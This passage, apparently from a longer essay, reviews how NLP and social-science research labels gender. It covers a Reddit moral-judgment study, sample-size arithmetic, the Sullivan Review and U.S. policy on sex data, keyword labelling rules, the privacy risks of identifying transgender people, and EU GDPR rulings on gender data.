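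*Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales, 2024) shows how useful two gender labels can be. The researchers tested whether readers of r/AmItheAsshole judge men more harshly than women. Among 250,770 posts from 2014 to 2020, they found 39,005 with a tag such as "F26" close to a word like "I" or "my". They then searched for other genders by looking for a two-digit number next to up to four capital letters, and inspected every tag that occurred more than twice. This produced another 309 posts, with tags such as "NB" (non-binary), "MTF" and "FTM". They dropped these posts because they were under 1% of the total.

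Removing posts with too few verdicts left 33,421, and readers blamed the writer in 22% of them. The odds of blame were 2.21 times as high for men as for women, which works out to roughly 31% of men's posts and 17% of women's.

Betti and colleagues then tested whether the writer's gender caused this gap. They used a language model to pair posts by men and women that described similar situations. Across 699 pairs, readers blamed the men 6 percentage points more often. Raters read 100 of the pairs and judged most of them similar. The gap was 3 points in the similar pairs and 30 in the others. Betti and colleagues conclude that men receive more blame mainly because they post about more questionable behaviour, except perhaps in stories about friendship and relationships. The true gap in similar pairs could plausibly be anywhere from −10 to 16 points, so a moderate bias against men remains possible.

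The 309 other posts were too few for this analysis. About 265 would have passed the same filter, and if the program had matched 6% of them, as it did for men's posts, there would have been 16 pairs. Betti and colleagues warn that their smallest topics, with 29 and 16 pairs, may be too small to show a modest effect.

### What small numbers justify

The usual margin of error for a percentage measured in a random sample is

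margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share and n is the number of people. The margin is largest when p is one half. Because n is under a square root, a group needs four times as many people to halve its margin.

| People in the group | Margin when the share is 50% | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.5 points | 34.5% to 65.5% |
| 309 | 5.6 points | 44.4% to 55.6% |
| 2,500 | 2.0 points | 48.0% to 52.0% |

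At Pew's rate, a survey of 2,500 American adults would include about 40 transgender or non-binary people. Reaching 2,500 transgender or non-binary people would require surveying about 156,000 adults. Comparing these 40 people with everyone else in the smaller survey doesn't help much, since the margin of error for the difference is still about 15.6 points.

A margin that wide is a good reason to report a wide range, collect more data, or leave a group out and say so, but not to count the 40 people as men and women. Counting them that way would remove the estimate for them without making the other estimates noticeably more precise, because adding 40 people to 2,460 barely changes the margin.

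Betti and colleagues did not relabel anyone, and they reported dropping 309 posts. But sample size doesn't fully explain that decision, because some of the posts were tagged "MTF" or "FTM", and many of those writers could have been correctly labeled as women or men in a two-value column.

The group was also large enough that Betti and colleagues could have made the simpler comparison and estimated whether readers treated these writers more like the men or more like the women. With 265 posts, the margin of error around a blame rate of 22% is about 5 points, while the gap between men and women was about 14. If a third of the posts came from non-binary people, the margin for them alone would be about 9 points, so the study could have detected only a large difference.

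A separate study could recruit more people from the small group, but separating the research also has drawbacks. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) points out that most research on "gender bias" compares cisgender men and women, while work on everyone else is classed as LGBTQIA+ bias, even though the two kinds of bias have similar roots. Separate studies can also make results hard to compare. For example, a study of non-binary people's posts on r/AmItheAsshole would need posts by men and women, judged under the same rules, to show whether readers treated the groups differently.

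### What "gender" means in a study

The sample-size argument assumes that the researcher knows what the two labels measure. Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, found that hardly any of the well-known studies he examined defined gender, and several did not say how they had assigned it. He gives researchers four guidelines:

1. State what "gender" means in the study.
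2. Use it only if the research question requires it.
3. Explain how each person got their label.
4. Respect the difficulties people may have when a form asks for their gender.

Larson's concern is partly scientific, since other researchers cannot check or repeat a study without this information. One of his examples is a 2010 study that used sororities, fraternities and hygiene products for men or women to find Twitter users to label by gender, then trained a program to predict those labels from tweets. If the program learns that women tweet about sorority events, the finding may only reflect how the researchers chose the women. Larson quotes an earlier warning by Bamman and colleagues that research starting from two categories "can only find evidence to support the underlying assumption".

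Os Keyes made a related argument in 2018 about human-computer interaction research and software that assigns gender. According to *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022), Keyes found that such work assumes that there are two genders, that nobody's gender changes, and that bodies determine gender. A system built on these assumptions cannot record a person who contradicts them.

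Keyword rules also make the first two assumptions, through their word lists and the way they handle conflicting matches. They look for what people write about themselves, so they don't rely on people's bodies.

To measure how common these habits are, Devinney and colleagues read 176 papers on gender bias in NLP, 126 collected in 2020 and another 50 sampled from papers published in 2020 and 2021. Of the 176, 95 (54%) never clearly defined gender. Using two categories was standard even among researchers who knew the limits of the approach. One team, for example, assumed a binary "to be compatible with existing datasets", but added that this did not reject non-binary gender. Each new dataset with binary labels gives later teams the same compatibility reason to use them.

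A newer survey, Ghosh and Wilson's *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem* (2025), found much the same. It identified 151 papers on gender bias in ten years of research at four major groups of AI conferences.

| Papers reviewed | Number | Used only two genders | Mentioned the limitation but kept two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devinney and colleagues, first group | 126 | 94% | About a fifth |
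| Devinney and colleagues, second group | 50 | 82% | About a third |
| Ghosh and Wilson | 151 | 91% | 75% |

The reviews drew on different conferences and periods, so the table does not show a precise trend. But it does suggest that researchers have become much more willing to mention the problem than to change their methods. In Ghosh and Wilson's field, the explanation researchers gave most often was that the available labelled datasets have only two genders.

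These figures are limited evidence about keyword rules, because only six of the 176 papers that Devinney and colleagues read used the gender of a text's author as their evidence of gender. Most used pronouns, names or lists of gendered words, which concern the people mentioned in a text.

The validity argument also does not rule out two categories. In an earlier study, Larson let participants type their gender into an empty box and received eight different answers. He grouped "F", "Fem", "Female" and "female" as "Gender F", and "Cis Male", "M", "Male" and "Masculine" as "Gender M". He acknowledges that the result was still binary, but he published the grouping, so readers can see it and disagree with it. By this standard, Welch and colleagues' labels are easier to defend than many others, because the team published its word lists and said that the labels did not refer to biological sex.

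### Recording sex instead

Some people would resolve the ambiguity by dropping "gender" and recording sex. The fullest case for this is the *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender* (Social Research Institute, March 2025), usually called the Sullivan Review. The British government commissioned it, and Alice Sullivan of University College London led it.

Sullivan's team argues that sex affects many parts of life, including health, pay and experience of crime, so governments need reliable data on it to find and reduce inequalities. The team recommends asking "What is your sex?", with the answers "Female" and "Male" and a note that the question refers to sex at birth. It prefers sex at birth to legal sex because the law differs between countries and may change, which would make figures hard to compare over time. It also says that surveys are meant to describe populations and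 cannot let each person express the full complexity of their identity.

The Sullivan Review recommends asking about sex and transgender identity in separate questions, with "non-binary" as a possible answer to the second. It says that combining them in one question makes it impossible to track how transgender people fare. The technical reason is multicollinearity, which means that two variables are so similar that an analysis cannot separate their effects. A question offering "male, female, non-binary" collects the sex of most respondents and the gender identity of a few, so its answers are nearly identical to the sex variable in a model that includes both.

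The review uses the 2021 census of England and Wales as an example of how poor wording can damage data. The census asked whether people's gender identity was the same as their sex registered at birth. The statistics regulator later withdrew the results' status as accredited official statistics because of quality problems.

American policy goes further under Executive Order 14168, *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on 20 January 2025. The order defines a female as a person belonging, at conception, to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell, and a male as one belonging to the sex that produces the small one. It describes sex as unchangeable and gender identity as too subjective to be a basis for identification. Its stated purpose is to protect women's opportunities and single-sex spaces, and to base policy and science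 on accurate categories. It requires federal forms that ask for a person's sex to offer "male" or "female" and bars them from asking for gender identity.

Both policies support collecting data on sex, but Sullivan's team also wants data on transgender identity, while the order keeps gender identity off federal forms. Without that data, agencies cannot use the forms to find out whether transgender people are treated differently, and researchers lose the figures they need to estimate how many people a two-value label misclassifies.

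Critics of the Sullivan Review reject its approach as well as its wording. The University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations* (2026) summarises the first peer-reviewed reply, by Jay Todd and Felicity Callard. They argue that the review would erase transgender and gender-diverse people from research, that compulsory recording of birth sex overrides participants' autonomy, and that it ignores the complexity of sex development. They also object to the review's support for recording sex by observation, which could misclassify cisgender people too.

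The charge of erasure is too broad, because the review recommends a question on transgender identity. It is stronger for small datasets, since the review tells organisations to consider the size of the dataset and of the group before asking that question, and many would probably collect only sex. The objection about observation is sound, and Sullivan's team partly concedes it by requiring records based on observation to be labelled as such.

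Campaigners also dispute the effect on data quality. Personnel Today quotes Keyne Walker of the campaign group TransActual as saying that the measures would make data on sex and gender "far less reliable". This could happen if transgender people skipped the question or answered with the sex they live as. In TransActual's *Statement on the Sullivan Review*, Kevin Guyan of the University of Edinburgh objects that a prominent "gender critical" academic led the review. People who use that term for themselves generally hold that sex cannot change and should take priority over gender identity in law and policy. That is a reason to examine the review closely, but it does not settle whether one question can measure both sex and gender.

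British official statisticians have not settled the matter either. The Government Analysis Function's *Developing sex and gender identity harmonised standards* reports seven roundtable meetings with government departments and a commitment to further work.

Even if datasets should record sex, a keyword rule is a poor way to do it, because a post rarely shows whether "I'm a woman" refers to sex or gender identity. A form can include a note explaining which one the question is about. Even on r/AskDocs, which asks posters to state their sex, a transgender man who writes "24M" may be giving his gender.

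If a rule labelled people by their own descriptions, it would give the wrong sex at birth for transgender men and women, but in a general sample this error would be small. Herman and Flores's figures imply that about 0.5% of American adults are transgender men or women, which is fewer people than the rule would mislabel because of jokes and quotations. So the labels could be used to roughly measure average differences between the sexes.

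The Sullivan Review calls for a sex variable that can separate the effect of sex from that of transgender identity. Labels from a keyword rule could not do this, because the rule records sex for most people and gender identity for a few, without marking which is which. The review criticizes the same mixture in survey questions.

### Who can say what someone's gender is

A more radical objection applies to every method except asking people their gender. Larson calls self-identification the "gold standard", and Sanchez and colleagues argue that nothing else can reveal a person's gender. Flesch and Burnett add that no name or photograph can rule out that a person is non-binary. A label of "man" based on a photograph is therefore a guess, even if the photograph is clear.

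This objection applies less to keyword rules, because they rely on what the person has said about their gender. If someone writes "I'm a woman" in a sincere post, a researcher who records "woman" is taking their word for it. But the researcher then treats a single sentence, such as Robin's from 2019, as a lasting answer, and the objection still applies to that.

Self-identification has limits too. Larson notes that a 76-year-old woman who has always lived in the United States and a 20-year-old who recently moved from Turkey to Germany may mean different things by "female". He still prefers self-identification, because it lets people speak for themselves.

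Refusing to infer gender at all would also have drawbacks. A reviewer of Larson's paper worried that his advice to avoid gender as a variable would discourage people from checking their systems for bias, and Larson agreed that gender is necessary for such checks. Flesch and Burnett similarly argue that governments often use counts to make policy and allocate money, so non-binary people are easy to overlook if nobody counts them.

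The objection to two-category labels is weakest in research on discrimination. A teacher who treats boys and girls differently is responding to the gender they believe each pupil to be. Larson says that a researcher studying this may need to know what the teacher believes, even if the pupil would disagree. The pupil's own answer is the right measure for other questions, such as whether transgender pupils feel safe at school. The choice of measure can change the result. Shugars and colleagues found that the gap in attention between men and women on X reversed depending on how they measured gender.

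The gender label in Betti and colleagues' study fits the study's question, because the readers who judged a post could see a tag such as "F26" in it and usually knew nothing else about the writer's gender. For this purpose, a non-binary person who typed "F26" belongs in the female group, as does anyone who typed it falsely, because readers would have taken the writer for a woman.

The same label is less suitable for Betti and colleagues' explanation of the gap, that men are more willing than women to post about their questionable behaviour. That claim is about the writers themselves, so here a false or outdated tag would be an error.

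A label also no longer reflects what readers saw if a researcher copies it to the writer's other posts, as Welch and colleagues' rules do. Someone who read Robin's advice on deadlifts in 2022 would not have seen the belt post and would probably have taken Robin for a man, but the keyword rule would label that advice "female".

Perceived gender can also have more than two values. Readers of r/AmItheAsshole who saw "NB" next to a writer's age knew the writer was non-binary, and could have judged the post more harshly because of it. Betti and colleagues dropped the 309 posts they could have used to test this.

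## Other ways to handle gender in a dataset, and their risks

Betti and colleagues found 309 posts with tags such as "NB" and "MTF". Researchers who find such posts can drop them or sort the writers into two groups, but they can also ask people their gender, widen the labelling rule, store more detail or record no gender at all. Each of these options corrects some errors but has drawbacks, and the options that identify transgender and non-binary people most accurately can also put them in danger.

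### Asking people

Researchers could send users a short survey, or recruit volunteers who answer questions and then donate their posts. If the gender question offered several answers, let people choose more than one and included a free-text box, Robin could answer "non-binary" today, whatever they wrote in 2019.

The best evidence on what researchers gain by asking people their gender comes from medicine. Hospitals often have no record of a patient's gender identity, so researchers infer it from diagnosis codes, prescriptions and words in doctors' notes. *When algorithms infer gender* (Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues, 2025) reviews 20 algorithms designed to identify transgender patients this way. Most of the studies checked their results by having someone read the records, much as annotators read Reddit posts, and several reported a precision of 95% or more.

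Two studies tested methods of finding transgender and gender-diverse patients against the patients' own answers. At a Boston health centre that specialises in LGBTQ care, an algorithm found 87% of the patients who had said they were transgender or gender-diverse, and 89% of those it flagged had said so. Among 1.5 million US veterans, a search for diagnosis codes found only 34% of the patients who had said they were transgender or gender-diverse, and only 48% of those it flagged had said so.

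Some of the other 52% may have preferred not to tell the Veterans Health Administration their gender. In the 2022 U.S. Trans Survey, 24% of respondents had not told their healthcare providers. Forms also cause errors. At one Boston hospital group, every patient flagged only because the sex and gender fields differed turned out to be cisgender. Another hospital's form had no "nonbinary" option, so non-binary patients had to choose "other". A free-text field avoids that problem, but someone then has to group the answers.

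Few people may reply. Suppose a researcher messages 10,000 Reddit users and 5% respond. At Pew's rate, about eight of the 500 replies would come from transgender or non-binary people. Welch and colleagues' rule would label 300 to 400 of the same 10,000 users without contacting anyone, and could label millions more. But the 500 replies would help test the rule, because they could reveal sincere but outdated statements that annotators would accept.

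### Adding patterns for more genders

A keyword rule can use more than two word lists. Karami, Kitzie and Webb (2018), in *Characterizing Transgender Health Issues in Twitter*, searched profiles for labels such as "FtM" and found 73 transgender men and 206 transgender women. Because they kept the two groups separate, instead of using a single "trans" class as *AskDoc* does, they could compare what each group wrote about health.

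Longer word lists also mislabel some people. *Investigation of Geographic and Macrolevel Variations in LGBTQ Patient Experiences* counts Twitter users as LGBTQ if their profile contains any of 11 words, including "cis", short for cisgender. A manual check of 200 of these profiles matched the label for 162, or 81%.

False matches distort a small group more than a large one. If a pattern found 50 non-binary users but also matched 50 other users who were joking or quoting someone, half of the "non-binary" group would be wrong. A small group is also easier to correct, since one person can read 100 matches in an afternoon.

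Researchers have done such checks on a larger scale. *Toward Using Twitter for PrEP-Related Interventions* describes a program that found 10,043 apparently gay or bisexual men, with a precision of 85%. Most of the wrongly matched users said in their profiles that they were transgender or non-binary. For *Mpox Discourse on Twitter by Sexual Minority Men and Gender-Diverse Individuals*, two annotators reviewed 2,687 of these users and kept 2,326, removing about one in seven.

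Flesch and Burnett recommend combining grammar with statements of gender identity and including an "unknown" class. They advise researchers to check samples by hand and to prioritize robust labels over finding as many people as possible. This advice suits rules for English text too, because leaving a non-binary user unlabeled only omits them from the results, while mislabeling them also distorts the results.

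An "unknown" class for ambiguous cases would still miss the non-binary writers who use only masculine forms, because nothing in their grammar is ambiguous.

### Reporting how many users are "unknown"

An "unknown" label takes almost no work to add, and the share of posts given that label helps readers judge how far to trust the other labels. On r/AskDocs, 39.0% of posts were labeled "female" and 8.7% "unknown". If the labels are right, women wrote between 39.0% and 47.7% of the posts, depending on how many of the unknown ones were theirs.

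If a rule labels only 4% of users, and 40% of those are women, the share of women among all users could be anywhere from 1.6% to 97.6%. A paper that reported only the 40% would leave out this uncertainty.

The label is more useful if researchers divide it by cause, for instance by separating users who made conflicting statements from those who matched no pattern.

### Storing the words and their dates

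A dataset can also keep what people wrote. If a file contains "she/they" instead of "female", later researchers can decide how to group those users. But someone could find a post's writer by putting its exact words into a search engine. Dorn and colleagues avoided this for pronouns by storing each user's combination as a five-digit code instead of quoting the profile.

The dates of statements help with people whose self-descriptions change. The simplest rule is to use only the latest statement, so a trans man's first "I'm a man" would correct his label. But one joke can then override 40 sincere statements. If one match in 50 gives the wrong gender, the latest match will be wrong for about 20 of every 1,000 labelled users. At Pew's rate, those 1,000 include only about 16 transgender or non-binary people, and not all of them will have changed how they describe themselves. So this rule could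 mislabel more people than it corrects.

Which of a person's self-descriptions to use also depends on the study. A trans man's latest statement is the best guide to his gender, including in his old posts. But a study of how readers treated him in 2015 needs a record of what they saw then.

### The eight-word rule, revised

Several of these options fit together in a new version of Welch and colleagues' rule:

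1. Search for "I am" or "I'm", with an optional "a" or "an" and an optional "trans", "transgender" or "cis", followed by a word from one of three lists. The first two lists are the original eight words. The third contains "non-binary", "enby", "agender", "genderqueer" and "genderfluid", with their spelling variants.
2. Have someone read every match from the third list and a sample of the others.
3. Store the month of each match.
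4. Count a gender if the user has at least two matches for it, if a person has confirmed a match by reading it, or if the user has no other matches.
5. If more than one gender counts, use the latest. If the user goes back and forth, or no gender counts, use "unknown (conflicting)".
6. Label everyone else "unknown (no match)" and report the size of both unknown groups.

The table applies both versions to invented users.

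| User | Matches, in order | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans woman | One "I am a trans woman" | Unknown | Woman |
| Non-binary person | One "I'm enby" | Unknown | Non-binary |
| Trans man who transitioned while posting | 40 "I'm a girl", then 5 "I'm a man" | Female | Man |
| Gender-fluid person | 6 "I'm a guy" and 5 "I'm a girl", alternating | Deleted | Unknown (conflicting) |
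| Robin | One "I'm a girl" | Female | Woman (wrong) |
| Non-binary woman | One "I'm non-binary", then 2 "I'm a woman" | Female | Woman (incomplete) |
| Man playing an elf in a small forum | One "I'm a girl" | Female | Woman (wrong) |

The revised rule corrects the first three labels. The gender-fluid person stays in the dataset, but without a gender label. If Robin had also written "I'm non-binary", a reader would have confirmed it and the label would be right. But Robin has posted only the sentence about the belt, so no rule that relies on self-descriptions can do better.

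Letting later statements override earlier ones fails for the non-binary woman, because her second description added to the first rather than replacing it. Allowing two labels per user would fix this, but the rule would then have to distinguish people who are both from people who have changed from one to the other.

Requiring two matches also protects users who write a lot. If one match in 50 is wrong, a man with 20 matches has about a 6% chance of two or more false ones, but a 33% chance of being deleted under the strict rule.

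Reading the matches would take the most work. Welch and colleagues had at most about 500,000 users with a gender label. If the third list matched 1.6% of that number, someone would have to read 8,000 matches. At one a minute, that is more than three weeks of full-time work. These estimates don't measure the rule's accuracy, which would require a test on real posts.

### Pronouns, perceived gender or neither

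A dataset could record only the pronouns that people list. This is enough for a study of how others refer to them, and nobody has to decide whether someone who lists "she/they" is a woman. The matches are also easy to check. Fränti and colleagues reviewed theirs by hand, and ten common patterns made up 94% of them. However, only a few percent of users list pronouns, and the method works only for English. Fränti and colleagues cite a study in which the practice peaked at 4 to 5% of Twitter users by 2022, so coverage may not improve.

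Another option is to have annotators guess each person's gender and call the column "perceived gender". This doesn't make the guesses more accurate, but it tells readers that they are guesses. Perceived gender can often differ from a person's own gender, even when the observer has met them. Gronsbell and colleagues review a study of a Sydney emergency department in which 22.6% of discharge letters for transgender and gender-diverse patients misgendered them or used a name they had given up.

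Annotators assigning the label should see only what the original readers saw. Researchers should also keep each annotator's answer, since disagreement among annotators is evidence that readers would have disagreed too.

Some studies don't need gender labels. *Models of Gender Dysphoria Using Social Media Data* tests programs that detect gender dysphoria in Reddit posts. Its researchers chose not to infer the writers' demographic traits, to protect their anonymity and because of ethical concerns about automated gender inference. The programs could classify posts without these labels, but nobody can use the data to check whether they work as well for trans men as for trans women. Leaving out the labels also doesn't remove all information about gender, since about half of the posts came from the forum r/GenderDysphoria.

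### How a list can expose people

The main objection to improving the labels is that an accurate set is also a list of transgender and non-binary people. Flesch and Burnett warn that states with policies against these groups could use gender inference to identify, target and persecute them.

The Advocate's *Kansas AG Kris Kobach uses transgender people’s social media posts* (2026) reports that lawyers for Kansas are using old posts in court to challenge the privacy claims of transgender people who are fighting the state's restrictions on driver's licences and restrooms. The state has voided 1,700 licences, according to The Advocate's *Kansas voided 1,700 licenses* (2026). The lawyers did not need a research dataset, because these people had already gone to court. But the case shows that a government may use a sentence that someone wrote years earlier for a different audience.

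Withholding such a dataset does not stop a determined searcher, since the posts are public and anyone can search for "I'm non-binary". But a dataset gathers scattered posts in one place and can preserve statements that people have since deleted. Someone could also use it to train a program that flags people who never mentioned their gender. The figures for Jaiswal and colleagues' model suggest that most of those flags would be wrong on an ordinary forum, so cisgender people could face harassment too.

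Several dataset makers have tried to reduce these risks without leaving transgender and non-binary people out of research.

### Protecting the people in the data

Karami and colleagues published only part of their search method, because transgender people are a vulnerable population, and they lightly edited the tweets they quoted. Searching for the exact quoted words won't find the original tweet, but a search by meaning might. Withholding part of the method means other researchers cannot repeat the search or work out whom it missed. It also conflicts with Larson's advice to explain how each person got their label.

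Flesch and Burnett withheld their collection of 18,662 texts by non-binary writers and released only the "je suis" expressions, each cut to four words. Thousands of people could have written a phrase as short as "je suis très fatigué", so it can rarely be traced to an account. Other researchers can check the grammatical classifications, but not whether each writer was non-binary. Flesch and Burnett accept this as a reasonable compromise.

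Access agreements keep more of the data usable. Emmery and colleagues replace the usernames and account numbers in their SOBR corpus, remove personal details from the text and share it only with people who accept its intended purposes. *Dataset for Identification of Homophobia and Transophobia in Multilingual YouTube Comments* (2021) also requires researchers to accept ethical criteria, and its annotators promised not to contact the people whose comments they read. *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) describes a set of images of cisgender and non-cisgender people that its makers share only on request. They feared, as community members had warned, that someone could use the labelled images to train a program to recognise non-cisgender people.

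An agreement binds only the people who accept it, and it can't undo a leak. A court may also be able to order a university to hand over its files. Deleting the link between labels and usernames protects people better, but Emmery and colleagues keep the original identifiers so that they can remove posts when users ask. Their code is also public, so someone who does not sign the agreement could build a similar corpus.

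Researchers using the revised rule could store the words it matched in a separate file with tighter access. The main file would list a transgender woman as "woman", without the phrase that reveals she is transgender. They could also publish only group totals if the groups are large enough.

### What European law protects

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets stricter rules for "special categories" of personal data, including data about health, sex life and sexual orientation. Gender identity is not on the list, as the law firm Baker McKenzie's *The protection of gender identity under the GDPR* points out. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, agrees in *Is gender identity special category data?*, but adds that the stricter rules apply if the data also reveal something on the list, such as details of medical care. Posts by transgender users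 of r/AskDocs would often reveal such details.

The EU's Court of Justice read the list broadly in a 2022 case about a Lithuanian rule that required an executive to declare the name of a spouse or partner for publication. According to *Special Category Edition*, a summary by the law firm Wyrick Robbins, data that could indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation fall under the stricter rules. A file that labels a writer "female" and includes her posts about "my wife" could reveal her orientation in this way. Even so, *Information on Gender Identity as Personal Data*, a comparison of EU and US law, describes the conditions for processing gender data as unclear in both.

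Two rulings in 2025 dealt directly with gender data and interpreted principles that apply to personal data in general, though neither concerned a research dataset. The first, Mousse (C-394/23), was about whether to collect gender at all. The French railway company SNCF Connect required customers who bought tickets online to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". The company wanted the titles to personalise its messages, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025).

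The Court held that requiring customers' titles was not objectively indispensable for a rail contract, because the company could address everyone with neutral wording. It also held that the company's commercial interest could not justify the requirement in certain circumstances, such as when customers' rights outweigh that interest because of a risk of discrimination based on gender identity. A French court then ruled that the company must drop the titles or make them optional, according to WindPress' *French Court orders end to mandatory gender titles on train tickets*. For dataset makers, the principle resembles Larson's advice to use gender only if the research question requires it.

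The second ruling, Deldits (C-247/23), was about correcting a label. Hungary had granted refugee status to an Iranian because of his transgender identity, yet its asylum register listed him as female. The authority refused to change the entry without proof of surgery. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025) states that a public authority must correct inaccurate data about gender identity, and that it may ask for reasonable evidence but never for proof of surgery.

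The Court also said that accuracy depends on why an organisation collected the data. If the purpose was to identify a person, the entry should refer to their lived gender identity. By this reasoning, "female" would be inaccurate for Robin in a dataset meant to record gender identity, while "girl" would be accurate in one meant to record what people wrote in 2019. Robin might still be unable to get "female" corrected, because the GDPR lets member states limit the right to correction for scientific research.

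In a later Hungarian case, a transgender woman asked for a correction to the national register of personal data and addresses, which listed her sex as male. Szabó (2026), in *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register*, reports that Hungary's highest court refused. The court reasoned that the register copies this entry from the birth registry and therefore records sex at birth. Szabó, who advised the woman's lawyer, argues that the register exists to identify people in the present, so the entry should match the way she lives. The column is called only "sex", which allows both readings.
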